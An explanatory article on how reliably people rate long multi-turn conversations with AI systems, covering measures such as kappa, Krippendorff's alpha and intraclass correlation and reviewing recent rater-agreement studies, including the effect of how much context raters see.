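# How reliably people judge long multi-turn conversations

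## What does it mean for raters of a conversation to be reliable?

Developers of conversational AI systems rely on people to judge the quality of conversations. A rater reads a transcript and scores it, or reads two and picks the better one. Developers use these judgments to train and compare systems, and to check the automated judges that now do much of the same work at lower cost. These uses all assume that a rating reflects the conversation and not only the rater. Statisticians studied how to test this assumption long before chatbots existed, mostly in medicine, psychology and text analysis, and AI researchers have adopted their measures.

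### The rating task

A typical rater reads a transcript that may have six turns or sixty. A turn is one message by one party, although some researchers count a user's message and the system's reply together, so "ten turns" can mean ten messages or twenty. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on extended exchanges with language models, gives each query and its response a single number in its notation and uses "utterance" for one message.

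A rater may have to judge the entire transcript once (a whole-conversation rating) or each of the system's replies separately (per-turn ratings). Participant raters judge a conversation they took part in, so they know what they wanted from it. An outside rater has only the transcript and must infer from it what the user wanted.

Two studies from 2026 gave raters different tasks. In *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026), a method for testing automated judges of AI agents, six people each compared 75 pairs of transcripts in which an agent dealt with a simulated customer of an airline, bank, shop or telephone company. For each pair, they chose the better transcript on one named criterion, such as friendliness or whether the agent resolved the customer's problem, and marked their choice as a guess, a leaning or a certainty. In *EthicMind* (2026), a study of ethical and emotional conduct in dialogue,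 raters compared two anonymised dialogues shown in random order. They judged by overall impression instead of a fixed scoring scheme and could declare a tie. A majority vote decided which dialogue won.

Training adds a further step, because people cannot judge every output a system produces while it learns. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters first rank several outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Where several people have ranked the same outputs, developers combine the rankings. They use the results to build a reward model, a second model that can score any output. Training then makes the system more likely to produce high-scoring outputs, so a mistake that most raters make can end up in the finished system's behaviour. Not all such training uses whole conversations. According to the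 *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), human labels calibrated that system's reward model, but the reinforcement learning ran on conversations cut off after the user's first message.

### Agreement, reliability and validity

Agreement is the extent to which different raters give the same transcript the same judgment. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between transcripts rather than from differences between raters or chance. Validity, a separate property, is whether a rating measures what its users want it to measure.

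Raters can agree perfectly and still give ratings that are worthless as a measure of whether the assistant helped the user. Suppose a user books a trip over a forty-turn conversation and mentions in the third message that she uses a wheelchair. Near the end, the assistant, which has been friendly throughout, books her a hotel with stairs at the entrance and no lift. Five outside raters have all forgotten the wheelchair by then, and each gives the conversation five out of five.

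Artstein and Poesio (2008) point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that raters can agree and still be wrong, just as two witnesses to an event can if they share a prejudice. They treat reliability as a precondition of validity. If raters contradict one another, either some of them are mistaken or the rating scheme does not suit the material, and nobody can yet trust the ratings as a measure of anything. Even when ratings are consistent, a researcher needs evidence from outside them to check whether they are correct, such as an error deliberately planted in the transcript or a record of whether a refund arrived.

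Efforts to raise agreement can even move ratings away from a common standard. *Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which six pairs of researchers each wrote their own instructions for rating chatbot replies on appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. Two of the pairs rated the same 50 replies repeatedly, discussing their differences after each round, until their agreement passed a preset level. Agreement between members of different pairs stayed lower because, as the recorded discussions show, the pairs interpreted the criteria differently. One pair judged information content by how specific a reply was, while the other counted sentences and checked facts. Crowd workers rating humanlikeness also agreed less with workers who followed the other pair's instructions than with those who followed the same ones. On information content, their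 agreement was poor in both cases. The study used single replies from systems of about 2020 to 2022, such as GPT-3 and BlenderBot 2, and its raters were the paper's own co-authors and crowd workers. The mechanism does not depend on these details, because any pair that reaches agreement through discussion may settle on a different convention from another pair.

According to Artstein and Poesio's summary, Krippendorff recommends using at least three raters who work independently and follow instructions fixed in advance. If raters confer or add new rules as they go, their data cannot show whether a new group would reach the same results.

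For some tasks, high agreement is the wrong goal. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They may stand in for the designers and apply the designers' standards to new cases; they may supply evidence, either about facts or about what the public thinks; or they may have some authority of their own because they represent the people a system will affect. Disagreement signals error in the first role, and in the second when the question is factual. When raters represent a divided public, their disagreement is part of the finding. Whether an assistant forgot that the user uses a wheelchair is a question of fact, but which of two condolence messages is more comforting may not be. If a team drops every rater who dissents on the condolence question, its data will be more consistent but will describe a narrower group of people. Most ratings of whole conversations mix both kinds of question, which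 makes a single agreement figure hard to interpret.

### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of transcripts to which two raters give the same label. This percentage overstates how reliable the raters are, because some matches happen by chance. Two people who label conversations "good" or "bad" by tossing coins will agree on about half of them. With three equally likely labels they would agree on about a third, so percentages from different rating scales can't be compared directly. Chance agreement is also higher when raters use one label much more often than the others.

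Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this in the case of two raters:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Aₒ is the observed agreement, and Aₑ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random but kept their own proportions of "good" and "bad". The numerator is the raters' agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and negative values mean worse than chance.

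Suppose two raters read the same 100 conversations. Each calls 90 of them good, and they give the same label to 86.

| | Rater B: good | Rater B: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: good | 83 | 7 | 90 |
| Rater A: bad | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Suppose two raters each call 90 of 100 conversations good and agree on 86 of the 100. By chance alone, both would say "good" to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the conversations and "bad" to 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.04 / 0.18, or about 0.22. It is low because the raters mostly disagree about which conversations are bad. Of the ten that rater A called bad, rater B called only three bad. If each rater had called half of the conversations good and they had still agreed on 86, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.72.

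Some statisticians regard this as a defect of kappa, since the same 86% agreement can produce such different values. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, points to Gwet's AC1 as an alternative that changes less when one label dominates. Artstein and Poesio defend the low value. They argue that reliability means being able to tell the categories apart, and that when nearly everything is good, a rater can reach high agreement without reading the items. They concede that the raters may well be right about most items. The low value matters for conversations with capable systems because bad conversations are rare and are usually the ones a developer is looking for. A sensible report gives both percent agreement and kappa, along with how often each label occurred.

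Projects rarely have exactly two raters who both label everything. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. It compares the average disagreement between two ratings of the same transcript with the average disagreement between two ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the first average to the second. Like kappa, it equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The calculation leaves out any transcript that only one person rated, because there is no second rating to compare.

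Alpha also lets the researcher decide how much each disagreement counts. On a five-point scale, ratings of 4 and 5 differ less than ratings of 1 and 5. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through a table in which four observers judge twelve items and 7 of the 48 possible values are missing. Alpha is 0.74 if the values are treated as categories, with every mismatch counting equally, 0.82 if they are treated as ranks, and 0.85 if they are treated as numbers on an evenly spaced scale, so a reported alpha is incomplete unless it states which treatment was used.

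For two raters and unordered labels, alpha is close to Cohen's kappa but not equivalent to it, although James describes it that way. Alpha calculates chance agreement from all raters' labels pooled together, and Artstein and Poesio show that this brings it nearer to an older coefficient, Scott's pi. In practice the values rarely differ by much.

### Strict and lenient raters

For numerical scores, medical and psychological researchers mostly use the intraclass correlation, which splits the variance of the ratings (their spread, measured in squared distances from the mean) according to where it comes from. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, explain it for repeated clinical measurements, and the reasoning carries over to transcripts directly. Each score is the sum of an overall average, the quality of the transcript, the leniency of the rater, and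 a remainder of noise. Write T for the variance between transcripts, R for the variance between raters' leniency and E for the variance of the remainder. There are then two versions of the measure:

absolute agreement = T / (T + R + E)

consistency = T / (T + E)

Consistency and absolute agreement differ only in R, the variance between raters' average scores, which absolute agreement includes and consistency leaves out. Suppose a strict rater gives five transcripts 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points on a seven-point scale, and a lenient rater gives the same transcripts 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The lenient rater's score is always two points higher, so E, the variance left after accounting for transcripts and raters, is zero, and consistency is 1. T, the variance between transcripts, is 2.5 and R is 2, so absolute agreement is 2.5 / 4.5, or about 0.56. An ordinary correlation between the two raters would also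 be 1 and would not show the two-point difference, a problem James warns about.

Which figure matters depends on how the scores are used. If both raters score every transcript from two competing systems, each rater's leniency affects both systems equally, so the comparison is still fair. If the strict rater receives most of one system's transcripts, that system looks worse than it is. Leniency also matters when there is a fixed cut-off. If every conversation scoring below 4 points is sent for review, the strict rater would flag three of the five transcripts and the lenient rater one. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both figures whenever they differ noticeably. Chang and colleagues give people's difficulty in keeping to an absolute scale as one reason for collecting preferences between two transcripts instead of scores.

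In these formulas, reliability depends on how varied the transcripts are as well as on the raters. Suppose raters are equally lenient and have a noise variance of 1. Their reliability is 0.8 on a mixed set of transcripts with a variance of 4, but 0.5 on a more similar set with a variance of 1, even if they work just as carefully. Raters who could easily tell a weak chatbot from a strong one may look unreliable when comparing two strong ones. A published value may also refer to a single rater or to the average of several, which is normally more reliable.

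### How high is high enough?

Most papers that call their agreement "moderate" or "substantial" take the words from Landis and Koch (1977), *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. Landis and Koch called a kappa of up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". They described these divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and drew them up to discuss one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients' records into four grades of certainty about multiple sclerosis.

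Other authorities use different labels or cutoffs. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* compares Landis and Koch's scale with that of the statistician Altman, who kept the same boundaries but called the lowest band "poor" instead of "slight". In the analysis of texts, Krippendorff at first accepted values between 0.67 and 0.8 for tentative conclusions only, and later described even 0.8 as a low standard. For the intraclass correlation, *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* uses Koo and Li's limits, which label values from 0.5 to 0.75 "moderate". A coefficient of 0.7 can thus count as substantial, moderate or good enough only for tentative conclusions, depending on the measure and the field. Artstein and Poesio reviewed a decade of practice and concluded that deciding what is adequate remains "little more than a black art".

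Small samples also make it harder to tell which band a kappa falls in. Lee and colleagues estimated that a kappa from 50 items is uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction, and one from 400 items by about 0.05. If a study of 50 transcripts reports a kappa of 0.58, the true agreement could be moderate or substantial.

How reliable ratings need to be depends on what they are used for. A decision about one conversation, such as whether to report it as dangerous, needs a dependable rating of that conversation. A good deal of random noise is acceptable when comparing two systems over thousands of transcripts, because it averages out. It is often acceptable in training data too. Artstein and Poesio report simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which machine-learning programs generalised well from noisy labels when the disagreements had no pattern, but poorly from labels with high agreement when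 the remaining disagreements were patterned. A shared, predictable mistake may therefore harm a reward model more than many careless ones, and an agreement coefficient is a poor way to tell the two apart.

### What a whole transcript adds

All of these measures apply equally to a single reply and to a sixty-turn conversation, but the rater's job differs. A long conversation gives the rater more to read and more opportunity to skim. The rater also has to remember what the user asked for and what the assistant promised, often over many screens of text, because the quality of a late reply may depend on what was said earlier.

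Raters can find some faults only by comparing distant turns. If an assistant gives a delivery date of Tuesday in one message and Thursday in another, each reply looks fine on its own. Li and colleagues make the related point, in formal terms, that a turn's quality depends partly on how it shapes later turns. A clarifying question that seems to waste the user's time can make the next ten messages unnecessary, but a rater who judges it before seeing what follows can't know that.

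Finally, a rater who scores a whole conversation has to combine many impressions into one rating. Li and colleagues can write the value of a conversation as a sum over its turns, but a person using a five-point scale has no such formula, and the instructions seldom supply one. Two attentive raters may notice the same faults and still give scores of 2 and 4, because one takes off a point for every mistake and the other considers only whether the customer got a refund.

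## How closely do raters agree about whole conversations?

Published figures for rater agreement about conversations range from barely above chance to perfect. Much of this variation comes from what the raters had to judge and how each team measured agreement, so no single value is typical. The fullest recent evidence on ordinary outside raters comes from a study of film recommendations, and it suggests that a single rating per transcript is unreliable.

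### Crowd workers and film recommendations

In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) tested whether outside raters can stand in for the people who took part in a conversation. They took 200 written conversations from ReDial, a public collection in which one person recommends films to another. They recruited 124 native English speakers through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants. Each rater read ten conversations and scored 18 qualities on a five-point scale, from the point of view of the person looking for a film. The qualities came from a questionnaire for users of recommendation chatbots and included accuracy, novelty, trust and rapport.

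One of the ten conversations was known to be poor and was included to catch careless raters. The team also added two attention checks and looked for people who had finished implausibly fast. Seven raters failed these tests. The other 117 supplied nine annotations each, 1,053 in total, and every conversation received between four and eight. The median rater spent about 23 minutes on the whole batch, or little more than two minutes to read each conversation and score it 18 times.

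The reliability of a single rating was highest for accuracy and satisfaction, at 0.30, and lowest for humanness, at 0.12. Averaging about five raters raised these figures to 0.69 and 0.41. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated on ranks, was 0.28 for accuracy and satisfaction and 0.14 for humanness. Müller and colleagues describe most of their alphas as moderate, but all are far below 0.67, the minimum Krippendorff once set for even tentative conclusions. They argue that low agreement among crowd workers often reflects real differences in perception, which is plausible for rapport but less so for accuracy.

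Both parties in these conversations were people, so the recommenders probably varied little in how human they seemed. That similarity alone lowers the reliability of the humanness ratings. Raters comparing a stilted chatbot with a fluent one might agree much more about humanness.

The one-way intraclass correlation, which counts every difference between raters of the same conversation as noise, was 0.00 for 17 of the 18 qualities. A problem in fitting the model seems more likely to explain these zeros than differences in raters' leniency, because such procedures can return a variance of exactly zero when the data are sparse. Müller and colleagues attribute the zeros to leniency, arguing that raters' different baselines hid the differences between conversations. That cannot be the whole explanation, because their formula for single-rater reliability also includes the variance between raters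 in its denominator, so leniency lowers that figure too, yet it reaches 0.30. The two calculations should give similar results when raters receive conversations at random, as they do for transparency, where both give 0.22. Alpha also falls when raters differ in leniency, and it stays close to the single-rater figures. The single-rater values of 0.12 to 0.30 are therefore the better guide to how reliable one crowd worker's score is.

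### Eighteen qualities or one impression?

The 18 scores also carried much less information than 18 independent scores would. When Müller and colleagues averaged the ratings of each conversation and correlated the qualities with one another, 13 of them fell into three tight groups. Satisfaction, trust and the intentions to use and to purchase formed the tightest group. User control, adaptability and attentiveness formed another, and the third contained six qualities related to competence, including accuracy, usefulness and transparency. Müller and colleagues conclude that the three groups amount to a single signal of overall quality. They call this a halo effect, in which a rater forms one general impression and repeats it under different headings.

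Given the pace at which people worked, the halo effect probably explains some of the correlation. But the same correlations would appear if good recommenders really are accurate, attentive and satisfying. A study could separate the two explanations by having different people rate different qualities of the same conversation. Any correlation that remained would come from the conversations themselves. Here every rater scored all 18 qualities, so the data can't show how much of the correlation comes from the halo effect.

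Humanness, rapport, interaction adequacy, novelty and explainability appeared independent of the other qualities. They also had the five lowest reliabilities, although novelty tied with two other qualities. Random error weakens correlations, so it may explain some of this apparent independence. For example, the averaged scores for humanness and satisfaction had reliabilities of 0.41 and 0.69. If the errors in the two scores were unrelated, the scores could not correlate above about 0.53, even if the underlying qualities were perfectly correlated.

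Under either explanation, a developer can't be sure whether a low score for attentiveness means that the system ignored what the user said or only that the rater disliked the conversation. Müller and colleagues recommend asking about a few core qualities, such as satisfaction and usefulness, and never relying on a single rater.

### Looking for a defined event

Agreement was much higher when trained raters looked for one specific failure. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, generated conversations between two language models, one of which played a client with a personal problem. Sometimes the client switched to the other party's role, a failure known as echoing. In one example, a client asked for help with financial planning and two messages later suggested that the other party draw up a budget. Two raters labelled a whole conversation as echoing if any message showed such a switch. They agreed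 on 92% of 200 conversations, none longer than 50 messages, with a kappa of 0.72. If both raters used the label equally often, these figures imply that they applied it to roughly one conversation in six. The raters had a description of the client to refer to, and every message was clearly marked to show who had written it.

In *When Patients Cut In* (2026), a study of medical chat systems whose patients interrupt them, two annotators judged 60 trials. They agreed in all 60 on whether the system had dealt with a particular question, and in 55 on whether it had covered the information it was meant to provide (kappa = 0.83). The five disagreements were mostly about how strictly to apply the criteria for escalation.

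Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) labelled 300 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats between volunteers and OpenAI's GPT models, by whether the chatbot had completed, partially completed or not completed the user's task. They agreed on only 62%, with a kappa of 0.25, although they had designed the study themselves. They disagreed largely over conversations that contained no task. If a user typed "Hi" and the chatbot asked what it could do, one of them tended to answer "completed" and the other "not completed". Of the 97 disagreements, 51 followed this pattern, with the same person choosing "completed" each time. Without these 51 conversations, agreement would have been 77% and kappa about 0.47. Removing disagreements always improves the result, but the calculation shows how much agreement can fall when there is no rule for conversations without a task.

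Raters can disagree even about short factual questions. For *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) wrote checklists of the information that a user with a harmless purpose would need from a chatbot. Each item was a question, such as whether the chatbot had recommended a certain kind of organisation. Two of the paper's authors applied the checklists, which averaged about 18 items, to 50 conversations and gave the same answer to 78% of the items. The paper treats this as evidence that even deciding whether a piece of information is present is partly subjective.

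### Judging naturalness, style and overall quality

The same paper reports the lowest agreement figure in recent work. Zheng and colleagues used a language model to write the user's side of their conversations, then asked 38 crowd workers whether the messages sounded natural. The workers rated 421 user messages in 125 conversations of 4 to 12 turns, with three raters per conversation. By majority vote, 82.1% of the messages were natural, and all three raters called a message unnatural in only 2.6% of cases. Even so, kappa was 0.057 and alpha was 0.069.

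Agreement was low partly because most messages received the same label, which tends to lower both coefficients. The raters also had very different thresholds. One called 11.9% of messages natural, while another called all of them natural. The majority verdict may still describe the messages fairly as a group, but with agreement this low, the labels are nearly useless for identifying which messages sound wrong.

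*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) reports per-turn ratings on a larger scale. Professional scriptwriters wrote dialogues averaging 11.29 turns on everyday subjects, such as a recipe or a cancelled subscription. At each point in a dialogue, five raters compared a model's next reply with the scriptwriter's. They scored how closely the two matched in content and style, and whether the model's reply was a reasonable continuation. The average kappa was 0.33, and all five raters agreed on about a quarter of the items. The paper presents this as a dataset of long dialogues, but the history a rater had to read averaged only 560 characters, or about 100 words, so raters disagreed this often even with little to remember.

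Two other studies found much more agreement about broad qualities. Gao, Roever and Lau (2024), in *Interaction Matters*, recorded half-hour conversations in English between Chinese speakers of the language. Eleven postgraduates and the first author, working in pairs, scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on topic management, tone, opening and closing. Alpha averaged 0.65 across the pairs. The number of turns per conversation is unclear. The paper gives an average of 1,760, which would mean about one turn per second, but it later divides all 120 conversations into 625 pieces of at most 12 turns, which would make the average far lower.

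In *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges* by Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), five language-technology researchers gave 600 chatbot conversations of 2 to 10 turns an overall score out of ten. All five gave the same score to 45% of the conversations, four agreed on 25%, and three on the remaining 30%. On average, two raters gave the same score about 70% of the time, which is very high for a ten-point scale. The chatbots may have differed so much that the verdicts were obvious (one advised a user worried about computer viruses to "maybe check the lights"), or the scores may have bunched around a few values.

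### Clinicians

Expert raters have reached some of their highest levels of agreement on health and therapy conversations. *K-Bench* (2026) tests language models in mental health conversations with simulated patients. Six clinicians, some of them trainees, rated the transcripts, with at least three rating each one. Each clinician filled in about 107 rubric entries per transcript. Pairs of clinicians gave the same answer to the same item in 89.4% of 22,816 comparisons.

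The 89.4% agreement is not corrected for chance, and the correction could make a large difference. For an item with two possible answers, 89.4% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.79 if clinicians chose each answer half the time. If they chose one answer 90% of the time, for example because most transcripts contained no serious failure, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, and kappa would be only about 0.41.

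For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations on five dimensions of safety, giving 1,350 ratings in all. Their overall agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.77, with a confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.82. Agreement on single dimensions varied and was less certain, partly because some dimensions had very uneven ratings. An overall figure can also be higher than the typical figure for one dimension, because if chatbots generally do well on one dimension and badly on another, raters who recognise that difference will raise the pooled value.

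These results may not be due to clinical training, because the clinicians also had a defined set of dimensions or a long rubric, while the crowd workers who rated film recommendations had a questionnaire and two minutes. Giving both groups the same transcripts and rubric would show how much the training adds. Researchers have done less work of this kind on tutoring conversations, where teachers could take the clinicians' role.

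The table arranges the figures by what raters had to judge and marks the per-turn ratings.

| What raters judged | Study | Material | Raters | Judgment | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System dealt with a particular question | *When Patients Cut In* | 60 medical chat trials | Two annotators | Whole | 100%, kappa 1.00 |
| System covered the required information | *When Patients Cut In* | 60 medical chat trials | Two annotators | Whole | 92%, kappa 0.83 |
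| One party took over the other's role | Luo and Laban | 200 model-to-model dialogues, up to 50 messages | Two trained raters | Whole | 92%, kappa 0.72 |
| Listed information was present | Zheng and colleagues | 50 chatbot conversations | Two authors | Whole | 78% |
| Task was completed | Hicke and Tomlinson | 300 real chats with GPT models | Two authors | Whole | 62%, kappa 0.25 |
| Items of a clinical rubric | *K-Bench* | Simulated mental health conversations | Six clinicians | Whole | 89.4% |
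| Five dimensions of suicide safety | *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* | 90 simulated conversations | Three clinicians | Whole | 0.77, chance-corrected |
| Topic, tone, opening and closing | Gao and colleagues | 120 half-hour talks between people | Trained students in pairs | Whole | Alpha 0.65 |
| Overall quality out of ten | Tang and colleagues | 600 chatbot conversations, 2–10 turns | Five researchers | Whole | 45% unanimous |
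| Accuracy; humanness | Müller and colleagues | 200 film conversations between people | 117 crowd workers, about five per conversation | Whole | Alpha 0.28; 0.14 |
| Content, style and reasonableness of a reply | Subasic and colleagues | Scripted dialogues, 11 turns on average | Five raters | Per-turn | Kappa 0.33, 25% unanimous |
| Naturalness of a user's message | Zheng and colleagues | 125 conversations, 4–12 turns | 38 crowd workers, three per conversation | Per-turn | Kappa 0.06 |

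### Do concrete questions produce more agreement?

The table appears to support the common view that raters agree more about observable facts than about general impressions. The clearest support comes from a study of single answers, in which the same people answered both kinds of question about the same material. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether answers by five language models were correct and how difficult the questions were. Average alpha was 0.60 for correctness and 0.21 for difficulty. Length and memory mattered little in that study, so the gap could be larger or smaller for long transcripts.

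Raters do not always agree more about concrete qualities than about general impressions. They agreed far less about task completion than about the tone of a half-hour conversation, though task completion is more concrete. Gao and colleagues also had their raters mark narrow features of language, such as reference words and listeners' short acknowledgements. Alpha was 0.63 for features of words and 0.64 for features of utterances, no better than the 0.65 for the broad scores. The pattern is weak even among the film recommendations. Satisfaction, a very general impression, tied with accuracy for the highest reliability, while explainability reached only 0.19.

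A shared rule for borderline cases may matter more for agreement than how concrete the question is. Hicke and Tomlinson had no agreed rule for conversations without a task, such as a user just saying "Hi", and the crowd workers who judged naturalness each used a different threshold. Gao and colleagues, however, described every point on their scales. For the closing of a conversation, a 4 meant that the speakers moved to the end naturally without summing up, and a 5 required a detailed summary. The raters then practised on six conversations and discussed their mistakes. The studies differ in many other ways, so this does not prove that the rules caused the agreement, but it suggests that raters who are asked "Was the task completed?" need a rule for conversations that have no task.

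Training raters together can also make their agreement harder to generalize. Gao and colleagues measured agreement only within pairs who had trained together, and newcomers with only the written guide might agree less. Lee and colleagues found such a gap between pairs of researchers who had settled on different conventions.

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The table mixes different measures of agreement. Unanimity among five people is much harder to reach than agreement between two. If each of five raters independently chooses the more common of two labels 80% of the time, any two of them will match on 68% of items, but all five will match on only 33%. Agreement also depends on the number of options. The raters of scripted dialogues had five options for content, three for style and two for reasonableness, and the 25% unanimity figure covers all three together.

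Uneven labels also distort the comparison. *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) compared two people's labels for five screening interviews. For rare events such as misunderstandings, alpha was low even though the raters mostly gave the same label. Neither rater found any impolite responses by the system, so they agreed perfectly on politeness, but alpha was undefined because it requires some variation in the labels. When raters find no instances of a fault, a team can therefore report either 100% agreement or no usable coefficient from the same labels.

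The choice of material can move a coefficient in the other direction. Subasic and colleagues included random replies and paraphrases of the scriptwriter's own reply alongside ordinary model replies. Raters agreed most on these two groups, which are easy to judge, so agreement about ordinary model replies was lower than the results for the full set suggest. Hicke and Tomlinson instead drew equal numbers of conversations that a model had labelled completed, partially completed and not completed, which gave them many more doubtful cases than a random sample would contain. When they reweighted the sample to match the full collection, the two raters' estimated agreement with the model rose from 52% to 72% and from 39% to 81%.

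Teams also differ in whose ratings they keep. Müller and colleagues excluded seven people after collecting their ratings. Zheng and colleagues screened crowd workers in advance, accepting only those with an approval rate of at least 99% on earlier jobs, but one rater still judged almost none of the messages natural. Dropping the extreme raters would probably have raised agreement without changing the messages or how anyone read them.

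Some published coefficients give the reliability of a single rater, and others give the reliability of the average of several raters. *Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training* (2026), in which three experts rated training dialogues, uses both for its graded scales. The film-recommendation ratings for accuracy have a reliability of 0.30 for a single rater and 0.69 for the average, and only the 0.30 applies to a project that collects one rating per transcript.

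## Do longer transcripts make ratings worse?

Most of the agreement figures above come from short conversations, but conversations with current systems can run to hundreds of messages. A longer transcript gives raters more evidence about the system but also more to read, remember and weigh, so ratings could get better or worse with length.

The extra evidence in a longer transcript can help raters a lot. If an assistant makes a serious mistake in 5% of its replies, at random, an excerpt with five replies has about a 23% chance of containing at least one mistake, and a transcript with thirty replies has about a 79% chance. A careless reader who overlooks half of all mistakes would still notice at least one in about 53% of the thirty-reply transcripts, compared with 23% for a perfect reader of the five-reply excerpts. The advantage is less clear when raters judge the overall quality of a conversation,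 because each additional reply gives them another impression to combine with the rest.

Agreement figures alone can't show whether longer transcripts make ratings worse, because reliability can rise while raters become less careful. Suppose all raters are equally lenient, and longer transcripts bring out differences between conversations, raising the variance between transcripts from 1 to 2. If the extra reading also raises the noise variance from 1 to 1.5, reliability goes up from 0.50 to 0.57, even though each rater makes larger errors. A good test would keep the question the same, vary only the amount of text, and check the ratings against a known answer.

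### The same replies with more or less context

Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, kept the replies the same and varied how much of the preceding conversation raters saw. They took 40 dialogues from ReDial, a collection of conversations in which one person recommends films to another, which Müller and colleagues also used. They treated the person recommending films as the system. Crowd workers in the United States saw a user's message and the reply to it alone, with three earlier messages, or with seven, which counted as the full context.

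Three workers judged each reply in each condition. For relevance, they decided whether the recommended film matched what the user asked for. In a separate task, where they could also see the user's next message, workers rated how useful the reply was to the user on a three-point scale.

| Earlier messages shown | Kappa for relevance | Kappa for usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Three | 0.61 | 0.68 |
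| Seven | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Agreement about relevance rose because users tended to say early what kind of film they wanted. If a user's latest message only asks for something similar, a rater who can't see the original request has to guess what it was, and raters guess differently.

Raters agreed fairly well on usefulness even without any history, because the user's next message served as direct feedback. The full history sometimes contradicted that feedback. Siro and colleagues describe a case in which the recommender suggests a film that has already come up, or that the user has already seen, and the user then says they will watch it. One rater trusts the user's reaction and calls the recommendation useful, while another marks it down for the repetition. A rater without the history sees only that the user is satisfied. As with the conversations in which a user typed only "Hi", the raters had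 no rule for this case.

Length itself is unlikely to have caused the drop, since seven messages of about 14 words each total roughly 100 words. The drop may also be partly due to chance, because a kappa calculated from so few items is uncertain. The rise for relevance is somewhat more reliable because it is larger and continues over both steps. It also happened even though workers earned the same for a task with seven earlier messages as for one with none.

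Raters who had not seen the earlier messages judged more replies relevant, and more replies useful, than raters who had. Siro and colleagues think the raters without context had no evidence against the reply and assumed that it met the user's request.

The verdicts changed more than the kappas alone would indicate. Usefulness labels from raters with no context matched those from raters with full context for only 15% of replies. If people assigned three labels at random, about a third would match, so the labels must have shifted in a consistent direction. Raters without context agreed with one another on verdicts that raters with full context mostly did not share. Relevance labels from the two groups matched for 61% of replies. The study had no ratings from the original film seekers, so it can't show which usefulness labels were right. For relevance, the raters who could see the request could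 judge better.

### One response or the interaction so far

A study of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, found a far larger difference in agreement, but it also changed what people were asked to rate. In *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*, Bodigutla, Wang and colleagues (2019) had eight people use Alexa to achieve 30 set goals. For half of the goals, the users scored each response from 1 to 5. For the other half, they scored the interaction so far after every turn (a request and its response). Outside raters then listened to the recordings and gave the same two kinds of score.

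The rank correlation between raters was 0.94 for single responses and 0.26 for the interaction so far. The outside raters' scores also correlated more strongly with the users' own scores for single responses (0.76) than for the interaction so far (0.36). *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas, 2019), a later version of this work, gives the correlations for the interaction so far as 0.20 between raters and 0.32 between raters and users.

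These results are weaker evidence than they look that people struggle to judge longer stretches of conversation. The raters of single responses could also see the full conversation, and their instructions told them to take the user's later reactions into account. The two groups differed most in their task. The raters of single responses decided whether Alexa had understood and carried out a request, while the other raters had to keep a running score and decide how much an early failure should still count after a later success. The two groups also judged different turns.

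In the later paper, raters who scored the interaction so far also had to mark where a new interaction began, because they were supposed to treat unrelated requests separately. Their agreement on this was low (kappa 0.16). An invented example in the paper shows how they could disagree. A user asks for music, then interrupts it to cancel an evening appointment, and Alexa apologizes instead of cancelling it. One rater might start afresh at the calendar request and score only the failure. Another might include the music that Alexa had played successfully. They would then give the same turn different scores even if they judged each response identically.

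Experience does not seem to explain the gap, because three novices who scored single responses still reached an average correlation of 0.75. Those responses were probably easier to score because most Alexa requests in 2019 were short commands that either worked or didn't, and the user's next words often showed which. A reply from a current assistant is usually harder to judge, since it may contain several paragraphs of advice.

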